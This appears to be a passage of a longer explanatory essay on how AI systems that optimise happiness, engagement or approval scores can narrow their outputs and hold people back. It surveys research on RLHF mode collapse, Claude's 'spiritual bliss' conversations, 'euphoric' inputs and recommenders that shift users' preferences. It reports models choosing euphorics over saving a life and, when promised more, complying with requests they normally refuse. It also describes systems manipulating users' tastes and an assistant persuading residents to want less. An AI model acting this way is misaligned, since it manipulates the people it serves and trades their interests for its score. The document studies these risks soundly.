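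A follow-up in 2023 compared the model with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The collapse onto 97 didn't appear. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers weren't consistently more varied than those of the other two. The researchers suggested that the drift penalty may be the reason, since it keeps an RLHF model close to its original spread of answers, while ordinary imitation training usually has no such penalty. In the formula above, this would mean that β was large enough to prevent the collapse.

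However, their measure could have missed the problem, because it used the probabilities for the next number, and a model can vary its words a great deal while always reaching the same outcome. The wedding stories, for example, might each have led to the party through different events. One experienced user found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry, regardless of the entropy figures.

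Training a model to give its best answer would reduce variety even if the reward were perfect, which also explains some of the narrowing. If a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, a good assistant should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" to four people and "no" to the fifth. This loss of variety is a fault only when the request has many good answers.

The correction rules out reinforcement learning as a necessary cause, but human ratings could still contribute, because training only on answers that scored 7 out of 7 also selects for approval. This evidence most likely means that any training that concentrates on preferred answers can narrow a model's output, by an amount that depends more on the details of the method than on its name.

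### Newer models and the same river

The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones also repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used embeddings to score how similar the answers were, where 1 means identical in meaning. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

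In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, a larger one calling time a river and a smaller one calling it a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found that the description was wrong because the answers had one dominant idea and a long tail of rarer ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers, while other answers compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. In a set of the original study's answers, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

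Their objection to the similarity scores matters more. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. A high score can therefore just mean that two texts are about the same thing. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity. But neither study asked people to answer the same requests, so it's hard to know how much narrower the models' range of answers is than a crowd of humans' would be.

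Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, but their data show heavy concentration in at least one case. When they excluded answers that offered several metaphors, the river's share rose to 85.1%. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, which suggests that the models can still easily produce the rarer ideas. Because a river isn't especially cheerful, these results concern repetition in general, and the book reviews remain the better evidence that models converge on cheerful answers. Whether repeated answers also narrow readers' ideas is a separate question.

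### Blissful conversations between Claude models

A model can also settle into an apparently joyful state when nobody is known to have rewarded joy. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model, which were given open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

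Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests that gave it a task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Jake Eaton, who interviewed Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic in *Claude Finds God*, described the two copies as converging in "some sort of feedback loop". This is plausible because each copy's warm reply becomes the other's prompt, so a tendency to reply with even slightly more warmth would build up. As a hypothetical example, if each reply were 5% more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about 40% more effusive after 7 turns and more than four times as effusive after 30.

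The comparison with the wedding model is loose because researchers were deliberately raising a sentiment score in that case. No such score is known for Anthropic's model, which the company says it trained for helpful interactions with users. Raters' preference for warm answers may have created the slight tendency that the loop then amplified, but this is a guess.

The state also seems easy to leave, or at least to avoid. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about 7 turns on average, usually with thanks and before any of the spirals or silence. The longer conversations happened partly because the copies couldn't end them. Yet when Anthropic later gave Claude the transcripts and asked it to interpret them, it described the conversations as joyful and worth continuing. Anthropic puts little weight on such replies because it didn't train its models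 to report accurately on their internal states.

### Optimising a model's own wellbeing

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), by Richard Ren and colleagues, describes an experiment that explicitly targets the wellbeing of the models themselves, or at least something that behaves like it. Ren and colleagues call this functional wellbeing, a term that does not imply the models are conscious.

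The researchers measured wellbeing in several ways across 56 models. In one, they asked models to rate emotions such as happiness and calmness on a scale from 1 to 7. In another, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) explains, they placed two conversations in a model's context, as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which it preferred. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each experience an average value with some random variation, using the values that best predicted the choices. The choices were consistent enough for this to work on a wide range of models. Creative work scored well above zero, tedious tasks scored slightly below it, and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules scored lowest.

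Ren and colleagues then searched for inputs, which they call euphorics, that would score as high as possible, guided only by which of two options a model chose. One euphoric for Qwen 2.5 lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, and ends with the word "enough". In contrived tests, models chose such a text over saving a human life.

To make the images, the researchers began with random noise and adjusted the pixels thousands of times. The finished images still look like noise to a person, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a laughing baby. The images recall Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard because they score very well on a learned measure of happiness but contain nothing a person would recognise as happy.

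The euphorics that raised the score also improved the models' reports about themselves and made their writing more positive. *AI Wellbeing* reports no loss of capability. Ren and colleagues take the agreement between the measures as a sign that they track one underlying thing. It could also mean that cheerful input makes all of a model's output more cheerful, including its ratings and its choices.

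*Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), a report for Fortune, describes an experiment that bears directly on stagnation. Researchers let models choose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric, and the models came to pick that option most of the time. When promised more of the euphoric, they also became more willing to carry out requests they would normally refuse. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to wireheading, though the choice was small and artificial and the models had little to lose. It doesn't show that a model would arrange the world to keep receiving the euphoric.

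Ren and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation for much of this behaviour. Companies reward models for sounding helpful and emotionally appropriate, so a model may have learned to act pleased by kindness and hurt by abuse without feeling either. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it remains unclear whether such systems have any welfare. Even if they do, he said, the feelings they express might belong to a character they are playing. In that case, a euphoric would make the character sound happier but might neither help nor harm the system itself.

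## Why a happiness score can count against lasting improvement

The town's assistant advised against the technical college because it expected residents to get used to it. Psychologists call this adaptation, the tendency of reported happiness to move back towards its earlier level after circumstances change. The accuracy of the assistant's prediction depends on how completely people adapt and which changes they adapt to.

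### How completely people adapt

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell suggested that people's feelings about new circumstances fade as they adapt, much as a new perfume is strong at first and soon hardly noticeable. They called this the hedonic treadmill. As *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life* points out, the theory implies that any effort to raise happiness in the long term is bound to fail.

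People seem to adapt fully to some life events but not to others. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, most of the evidence for adaptation comes from studies of a single life event that compare different people at one point in time. Such studies can't show how happy each person was beforehand. Research that follows the same people for years has had more mixed results. Ed Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, found that people adapted completely to marriage, but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which the death of a spouse, divorce and unemployment all led to lasting declines in wellbeing, while the gains from marriage and childbirth faded. By contrast, *A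 Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains* describes a study in which neither divorce nor widowhood had a long-term effect, but unemployment still lowered wellbeing after five years.

Because some losses last while the best-studied gains tend to fade, an assistant guided by a happiness score would have good reason to prevent mass unemployment but much less reason to pursue an improvement that people would soon take for granted. However, these studies cover a handful of personal events, and none shows how long a town's residents would go on enjoying a college.

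Some adaptation may also be a change in how people rate their feelings rather than in the feelings themselves. When their surroundings change, people might start using "feeling happy" to mean a different level of happiness. An 8 given after the college opened could then reflect more happiness than an 8 given before, and the score would not show the improvement.

### Happiness as a gap between outcome and expectation

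One explanation for adaptation is that happiness depends on how outcomes compare with what people expected. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested this with 26 people in a brain scanner. Each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, and rated their current happiness after every two or three choices. On average, their money grew from £20 to £28.51, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance.

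The ratings fitted an equation with three influences: recent certain rewards, the average payouts of recently chosen gambles, and recent surprises. A surprise is the difference between a gamble's actual payout and its average payout. A gamble that paid nothing lowered happiness if the alternative was winning £2, and raised it if the alternative was losing £2. The influences faded quickly. For a typical participant, £1 received five choices ago had 8% of the effect of £1 received just now.

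The same equation fitted data from 18,420 players of a smartphone version. In its replication atlas, FORRT lists one replication of the work, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), and says it mostly confirmed the results.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned the idea into a definition for artificial agents, leaving aside whether such agents feel anything. An agent keeps an estimate, V, of the total reward it will receive in future, with later rewards counting for less. Its happiness at each step is

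reward + γ × new estimate − old estimate,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this quantity the temporal-difference error, and many algorithms learn by using it to correct their estimates. In one of the paper's examples, an airline passenger called Mary gets a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but her estimate of the future falls so far that she is unhappy overall.

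On this definition, happiness comes from luck or from having expected too little. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is, because it underestimates nothing and its good and bad luck cancel out on average.

They also consider how an agent could maximise its own happiness. It can't control luck, but it could keep its expectations permanently low. Suppose the worst possible reward is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent fixes V, the value it expects from each state, at −10 whatever happens. Its happiness at every step is then the reward plus 1, which is always positive. But all actions would look equally bad, so the agent would have no sensible way to choose between them. In another example, an agent can stay where it is and receive nothing, or accept a reward of −1 once to reach a state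 that gives 2 at every step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, and its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent is unhappy for one step, then happy until it has learned to expect the 2.

A system in charge of people's happiness could lower their expectations. Rutledge and colleagues calculate that an airline announcing a one-hour delay could leave the average passenger happier by first warning of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay. They add that such a warning could have other drawbacks for the airline, and that low expectations make people less happy while they wait. A more lasting method would be to shrink people's wants to fit what is available. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences.

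The evidence for happiness as surprise is weaker than the size of the smartphone study suggests. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed its data, their definition had an average correlation of 0.56 with players' ratings. The equation from the original study reached 0.60, but adding up recent rewards reached 0.59. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the average prize was close to zero, which made rewards and surprises nearly the same. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the two better. Their 75 participants bet on races between two cars, with prizes of random size, and had to learn which car was more likely to win. Happiness depended more on how surprising it was to win or lose than on how surprising the amount was. This supports a role for expectations in mood over a few minutes, but it is less certain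 that the same mechanism explains how people get used to a marriage or a new job over several years.

### A score that fades

An invented model shows what adaptation does to a system that adds up happiness scores. Let r be how well people's lives are going in a given period, and let b be a baseline, the level they are used to. The score is the gap between the two:

h = r − b.

After each period, the baseline moves a fraction α of the way to r. If α is 0.5, people get used to half of any remaining difference each period. At the start they are fully used to life as it is, so the score is zero. Adding a constant to every score, such as the town's 8.1, would not change how plans compare.

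The baseline moves by αh each period, so each score equals that movement divided by α. The scores therefore add up to the total movement of the baseline divided by α. If life settles at a new level, the baseline eventually reaches that level too, which gives

total of all scores = (final level − starting level)/α.

A permanent gain of one point therefore adds only 2 points to the total happiness score when α is 0.5, even if people enjoy the better life for a thousand years. It adds the same 2 points whether it arrives next year or in fifty years, provided the system doesn't discount the future. A festival that improves life for one period and then ends adds nothing to the total, because the initial rise in the score and the later drop cancel out.

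*Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for the baseline in a more detailed simulation of income and wellbeing. When the simulated people adapted, average income could keep growing with almost no rise in average wellbeing, whereas without adaptation both rose together. Because the researchers built adaptation into the simulation, this result illustrates what the rule implies and isn't evidence that people follow it. They note that studies of real countries conflict on whether wellbeing rises with income over time.

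### A reform the optimiser rejects

Suppose a reform makes life 3 points worse for two periods and then 1 point better forever, and α is 0.5. The reform could be building a college, or a moral reform that many people find uncomfortable at first.

| Period | Level of life (r) | Baseline (b) | Score (h) | Score with losses doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| 2 | −3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
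| 3 | 1 | −2.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.625 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| All later periods | 1 | rises towards 1 | 1.625 in total | 1.625 in total |
| Total | | | 2 | −2.5 |

If a planner added up the levels of life instead of the happiness scores, the reform would break even after eight periods and be 92 points ahead after a hundred. The happiness scores add up to only 2, and most of the positive part comes from relief in period 3, when life improves for people who have got used to something worse. The town's assistant expected no such relief when the works ended, so reform does better in the model than in the original example.

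A total of 2 is still better than the zero for doing nothing, so a patient optimiser that treats gains and losses equally would go ahead. With losses counted double, the total falls to −2.5 and it would reject the reform. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the total becomes

(final level − starting level)/α − (λ − 1) × L,

where L is the sum of all the negative scores with their minus signs removed. Here L is 4.5, so the optimiser rejects the reform whenever λ is above about 1.44.

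Published estimates of λ are higher than that. Daswani and Leike used an average of 1.7 from the earlier gambling study, which, with two smaller adjustments, raised their definition's correlation with reported happiness from 0.56 to 0.60. Dignum and colleagues use 2.25, a figure from research on how people judge gains and losses. Neither figure measures how much more strongly people feel a lasting loss than a lasting gain. *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, a study of twins, does report lower wellbeing among adolescents with more negative life events and almost no correlation with positive ones, though this doesn't establish causation. Designers might also weight losses more heavily as a precaution against harm.

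Loss weighting especially penalises temporary experiments. If people try something and later go back to their old life, the final level equals the starting level, so the first part of the formula is zero and only the penalty remains. The experiment therefore always scores below doing nothing, however good life was while it lasted. Ten periods in which life is 4 points better, followed by a return to normal, score about −8 when losses count double. This gives an optimiser a reason not to start a trial it expects to reverse, apart from any unpleasantness during the trial.

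A short evaluation window can lead to the same refusal even without loss weighting. The reform scores −4.5 over two periods and −1.25 over three, and its total becomes positive only from the fourth. If each period is a year and the council reviews the assistant every two years, the assistant scores higher by advising against the reform each time.

### What the refusal depends on

A system maximising this score would still make small improvements indefinitely, because when life gets steadily better, the baseline never quite catches up and the score stays positive. With α at 0.5, a rise of 0.1 points per period eventually gives a score of 0.2 per period for as long as the rise continues. But the system may reject improvements that first make life worse if it also weights losses more heavily than gains or stops counting too soon.

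The result also depends on assuming that people adapt completely. Suppose the baseline moves towards 90% of any change in life instead of all of it, so that a tenth of each gain never fades. With losses doubled, the reform's gains then make up for its losses after 35 periods at the new level, so a system would accept the reform only if it planned far enough ahead to include those periods. Partial adaptation may often be the more realistic assumption, since people seem to adapt only partly to some events. But the studies of marriage and unemployment suggest that the lasting part could be larger for losses than for gains, which would again favour leaving things as they are.

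The model also assumes that the same people live through the whole reform. Nicholas Agar argues in *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good as we think* that people raised with a technology find it normal, so progress makes later generations less happy than we imagine when we picture ourselves in their place. Residents who grow up with the college would start with a baseline of 1 and get no boost from it. If everyone who had endured the works moved away as soon as the works ended, the scores would total −4.5, the same as with the two-period window. Agar doesn't conclude that progress is worthless. When a reader asked why people used to dirty streets would ever want clean ones, he replied that getting used to conditions doesn't mean finding them perfect.

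### How dissatisfaction can help an agent explore

If adaptation makes gains fade, it is natural to ask what use it is. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, suggest that it helps agents learn. They simulated agents on a 7-by-7 grid with walls, a few harmful squares and one square with food. An agent received an objective reward of 1 for each step on the food square, and the researchers judged it by its total objective reward. But the agent learned from a subjective reward, which could combine three parts:

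- the objective reward itself, r;
- the gap between r and what the agent had come to expect from that action;
- the gap between r and a fixed aspiration level, ρ.

The second part models adaptation and the third models comparison with a standard. For each combination, Dubey and colleagues searched for the settings that earned the most objective reward across 100 versions of the grid.

| What the agent learned from | Food stays in place (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
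|---|---|---|
| Objective reward only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Gap from expectation only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Gap from aspiration only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both gaps | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped by steering the agent away from empty squares. An agent that learned only from objective reward gave an empty square a value of zero, the same as a square it had never visited, so it wandered at random. An agent with a high aspiration level gave the empty square a negative value, so it moved on to new squares.

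Adaptation helped most when the food moved. In a simplified world with four squares, the agent using only objective reward came to value the food square at about 100, and it was still waiting there 50 steps after the food had gone. When an agent's reward included both gaps, its value for that square settled at only 1.04, so it left after finding no food there a few times.

Dissatisfaction wasn't always useful. When agents chose among ten options that were almost equally good, comparison lowered their subjective reward without improving their choices. On a larger grid where food was harder to reach, some agents with a fixed aspiration level learned to avoid the food, because eating sent them back to squares they had learned to rate poorly. The agents were also very simple learners, and the researchers had tuned their aspiration levels. Exploration doesn't have to come from anything like unhappiness.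 In a test with ten options of fixed average value, a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried options earned 4,876 points, against 4,796 for the best comparing agent.

Still, the simulations show why a feeling can be useful to the agent that has it but a misleading target for another system. A resident who gets used to her job and becomes restless might look for a course in electrical work. Because restlessness lowers her mood score, an assistant that maximises the score would try to remove the feeling, perhaps with another concert.

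The best agent on the grid with fixed food had an aspiration level of 0.9, and the comparison part of its reward had a weight of 0.4. Based on the published figures, its total subjective reward was roughly 0.4 × (2,097 − 0.9 × 2,500), or −61. Dubey and colleagues also describe an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1, which gets positive subjective reward from empty squares and will probably never find the food. With the same weight, 2,500 steps on empty squares would give it a subjective total of +100. A designer who chose between the two by subjective reward would therefore pick the agent that found no food.

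## Making people easier to satisfy instead of improving their lives

The grid agent that scored well on empty squares had low standards because its designers set them low. People's standards can also fall, and a system that maximises people's satisfaction may score higher by lowering those standards.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach a bunch of ripe grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls a preference adaptive when people adjust what they want to what they think they can get. Elster raises this as a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes is no loss to him, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is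 a poor reason for keeping them from him.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his example of a person who is underfed, unsheltered and ill, yet ranks high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen took this as a reason not to measure wellbeing by happiness or satisfied desires at all. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a list of basic capabilities, which are things a person should be able to do or be. She is concerned with people who don't want something on the list because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has distorted their wants.

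It isn't clear how common this is. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a long-running study of British people born in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. But David Clark, reviewing the evidence in development studies, found only limited support for the idea that people adapt to poverty.

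### One score for two different outcomes

An invented model shows why this matters for an optimiser. Let c be how good conditions are in the town and w how good residents want them to be. Their satisfaction is 10 − (w − c), or 10 if they already have everything they want.

| What the assistant does | Conditions (c) | Wants (w) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Gets the college built | 7 | 7 | 10 |
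| Persuades residents they don't need one | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Building a college and persuading residents that they don't want one would produce the same satisfaction score, so nobody could tell from a score of 10 which had happened. An AI system optimising the score would choose the cheaper option, and sending messages costs less than building a college. Measuring living conditions separately from satisfaction, as the OECD's wider framework does, would show which had happened.

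Shrinking people's wants also makes later improvement less likely. Once residents want only 5, the college adds nothing to the score. A day trip to a neighbouring town with a college might raise their wants back to 7, which would lower satisfaction to 8 and give the assistant a reason to discourage the trip.

### How a system could learn this unintentionally

A system can learn to change people even if nobody instructs it to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. Its accuracy improves if it gets better at predicting or if users become easier to predict, so it has an incentive to change them. Such an incentive can be hidden, meaning that the system wouldn't learn to act on it however long it trained. This would usually be true of a system that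 learns only from the result of its latest prediction, because changing users improves accuracy only on later predictions.

Krueger and colleagues tested how easily a different training method could bring out such an incentive. In one game, a learner chooses each turn whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next turn's reward by a whole point. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per turn, and always defecting averages −0.5. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should defect every time, and the ordinary learners almost always did.

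The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, although nobody had changed the reward. One likely reason is that learners that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores when the best were chosen for copying. In a recommender, the equivalent of cooperating would be giving up a few correct predictions today to have more predictable users next month.

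The team also built a toy news site where users become more interested in the types of article they are shown and visit less if they dislike what they see. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built these changes into the site, so the experiment shows only that a training method can strengthen them. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems may seem safer than the stronger ones that replace them. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner gets any later benefit, worked in the simple games but not on the news site.

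### Why predictable people score well

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how this could affect people's tastes. In their model, a user picks an item with probability proportional to the item's share of the feed times exp(βv), where v is how well the item fits her tastes and β is how consistently she acts on them.

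Suppose a feed offers equal numbers of two kinds of item, worth 1 and 0 to her. With β at 1, she picks the better kind e/(e + 1) of the time, or about 73%. With β at 4, she picks it about 98% of the time. Her average engagement rises from 0.73 to 0.98, although the feed is no better and she likes the items no more than before. A recommender can therefore raise engagement by moving people towards tastes they act on consistently. Someone who tries things on a whim, perhaps before discovering a new interest, lowers the average.

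In the simulation, β peaked at 1 for one set of tastes and at 4 for another. Like the fox, the users also drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised engagement one step at a time, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long run. They also trained versions of both with a penalty for shifting preferences, which gave equal weight to users' current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by each set of tastes.

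| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the most engaged users, but the content it showed them was worth roughly nothing by their original tastes. It had pushed them towards one narrow range of tastes. Adding the penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The items then suited users' original tastes better than their current ones, so the recommender was to some extent serving people as they used to be. The researchers say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

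They hope companies will forecast such changes before releasing a recommender, by training a model on past data to predict how users' tastes change. In their tests, a learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the long-run one's value by users' original tastes, giving 1.28 instead of −0.08. All the users were simulated, unlike those in the chatbot experiments described in the next section. The researchers also chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change people. The results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often it occurs on real platforms.

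### Whose preferences should count?

If preferences change, a designer has to decide which ones the AI should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A standard Markov decision process, which models step-by-step decisions, has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version adds cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects a person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

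In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original values. Over ten steps, the totals are as follows.

| What the AI does | Judged by Bob at the start | Judged by Bob the conspiracy theorist | Judged at each step by Bob as he is then |
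|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always shows him theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

A recommender that maximises engagement roughly matches the last column, so it would convert Bob. Over H steps, converting him earns 100(H − 1) − 100 and leaving him alone earns 10H, so conversion earns more when H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which one action permanently changes a person's reward function. If the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than anything achievable without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Planning over a shorter period removes that incentive but can create others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but loses users' trust later.

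The paper then gives another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of this but object to what happens to Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can treat them differently.

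Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment and find a serious flaw in each.

| The AI should satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It gains by making people easier to please |
| Their final preferences | Any influence is fine if they end up approving |
| Their initial preferences | It can lock people in |
| The preferences they would have had without the AI | It can't help them develop beyond those, and may still influence them badly |
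| Their preferences at each moment, with all influence forbidden | It often has to do nothing |
| Their preferences at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set they could come to have, at least as well as doing nothing would | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The notions therefore either allow unwanted influence or are too risk-averse to be very useful. The examples are tiny, but one counterexample is enough to show that a notion can fail. The paper also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how it changes. Real designers would have to estimate these, which makes the problem harder.

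### Forbidding influence also stops change

An AI that tries to satisfy a person's initial preferences can end up actively resisting change. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, and later loses interest by chance. The policy that best satisfies his initial preferences is to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because each time he would say he wanted more of the same.

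A ban on all influence avoids that kind of interference but causes its own form of stagnation. Diana's trainer would leave her on the couch every day. The town's assistant couldn't tell residents what a technical college offers, because some of them might start to want one. A rule meant to protect people from manipulation would keep the town much as the mood score does. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. The former is often better because it doesn't try to stop people from responding to good arguments or evidence.

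### A simulated life stuck at the third need

A system can also hold people back without changing what they want. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) simulates a person who lives on an 8-by-8 grid and has the five needs in Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physical needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. Each need has a level from 0 to 100 that falls by 1 every step. The simulated person follows fixed rules. They go to the most attractive square they know of for their lowest unmet need in the hierarchy, and stay until that need is full or a lower one runs out.

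A square can be attractive without working well. An ordinary square adds 7 points per step to a need, or 6 after the usual decline, so it fills an empty need in about 17 steps. In one environment, Lehman added belonging squares that were more attractive but added only a quarter as many points. After the decline, they gain 0.75 points per step and would take about 133 steps to fill the need. The agent's food level drops from full to empty in 100 steps, so the agent has to leave before its need for belonging is full, and it rarely gets as far as esteem.

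Lehman then let an evolutionary algorithm redesign the environment, starting from one in which attractive squares worked well. The algorithm could change the number of squares and, for belonging, how attractive and effective they were. It pursued one of two objectives.

- When it maximised flourishing, measured by the average number of needs met, it made belonging squares both attractive and effective. Engagement rose as well, because the agent spent less time wandering.
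- When it maximised engagement, both measures improved at first. Flourishing then fell as the algorithm filled the grid with attractive belonging squares that barely worked.

Because of the early improvement, a designer who checked only the first results would have concluded that engagement was a good proxy. In a later experiment, Lehman turned the agent's movements into a diary and labelled the less effective belonging squares as social media. The agent kept repeating a cycle of 75 minutes of work, 280 of browsing and 75 of eating, which is stagnation in the sense defined earlier.

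Lehman calls the result intuitive given the assumptions, which left the algorithm free to separate attractiveness from effectiveness and meant the agent could never learn that a square was a waste of time. Maslow's hierarchy is also a simplified theory. Above all, the simulation assumes that flourishing can be measured and that maximising the measure is harmless. Lehman says both assumptions are false, and that a system maximising some measure of wellbeing could become paternalistic.

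### Telling help from manipulation

One objection is that all help changes preferences. A good teacher makes pupils want to read more, and many people see a therapist because they want to change. If such influence is acceptable, a designer needs a way to distinguish it from what happens to Bob.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve doesn't work, because the influence may have produced the approval. Asking them beforehand has the opposite problem, because Diana would refuse, and so might anyone who can't yet imagine the benefit. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the AI at least shows what the AI changed. But people can become resigned without AI, and by this test an AI that left them that way would have done nothing wrong.

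Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that whether one is rational depends on how the person appraises the preference itself. A runner who ruins her knee and comes to love swimming may know why her tastes changed and be glad they did. The fox probably wouldn't be glad if he understood why he had stopped wanting the grapes. This is a better test than asking whether someone is satisfied, but it depends on what the person knows. The orphan raised in a monastery might sincerely endorse his wish to stay without knowing what a gardener's life is like.

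Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes, relies on an outside standard. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and probably wouldn't have formed in better ones. This could cover Sen's hungry and contented person but probably not a well-fed resident who has stopped wanting a college, so the definition applies better to severe deprivation than to mild stagnation. Khader also warns that outsiders can mistake a real obstacle for a state of mind, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

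In Lehman's simulations, a language model that saw only the agents' activities judged that heavy users of social media weren't flourishing, including those Lehman had designed to thrive on it. It could tell which users were thriving once it could ask them about their experience. But other language models played the users and described their problems openly, whereas someone whose wants had shrunk might report that everything was fine.

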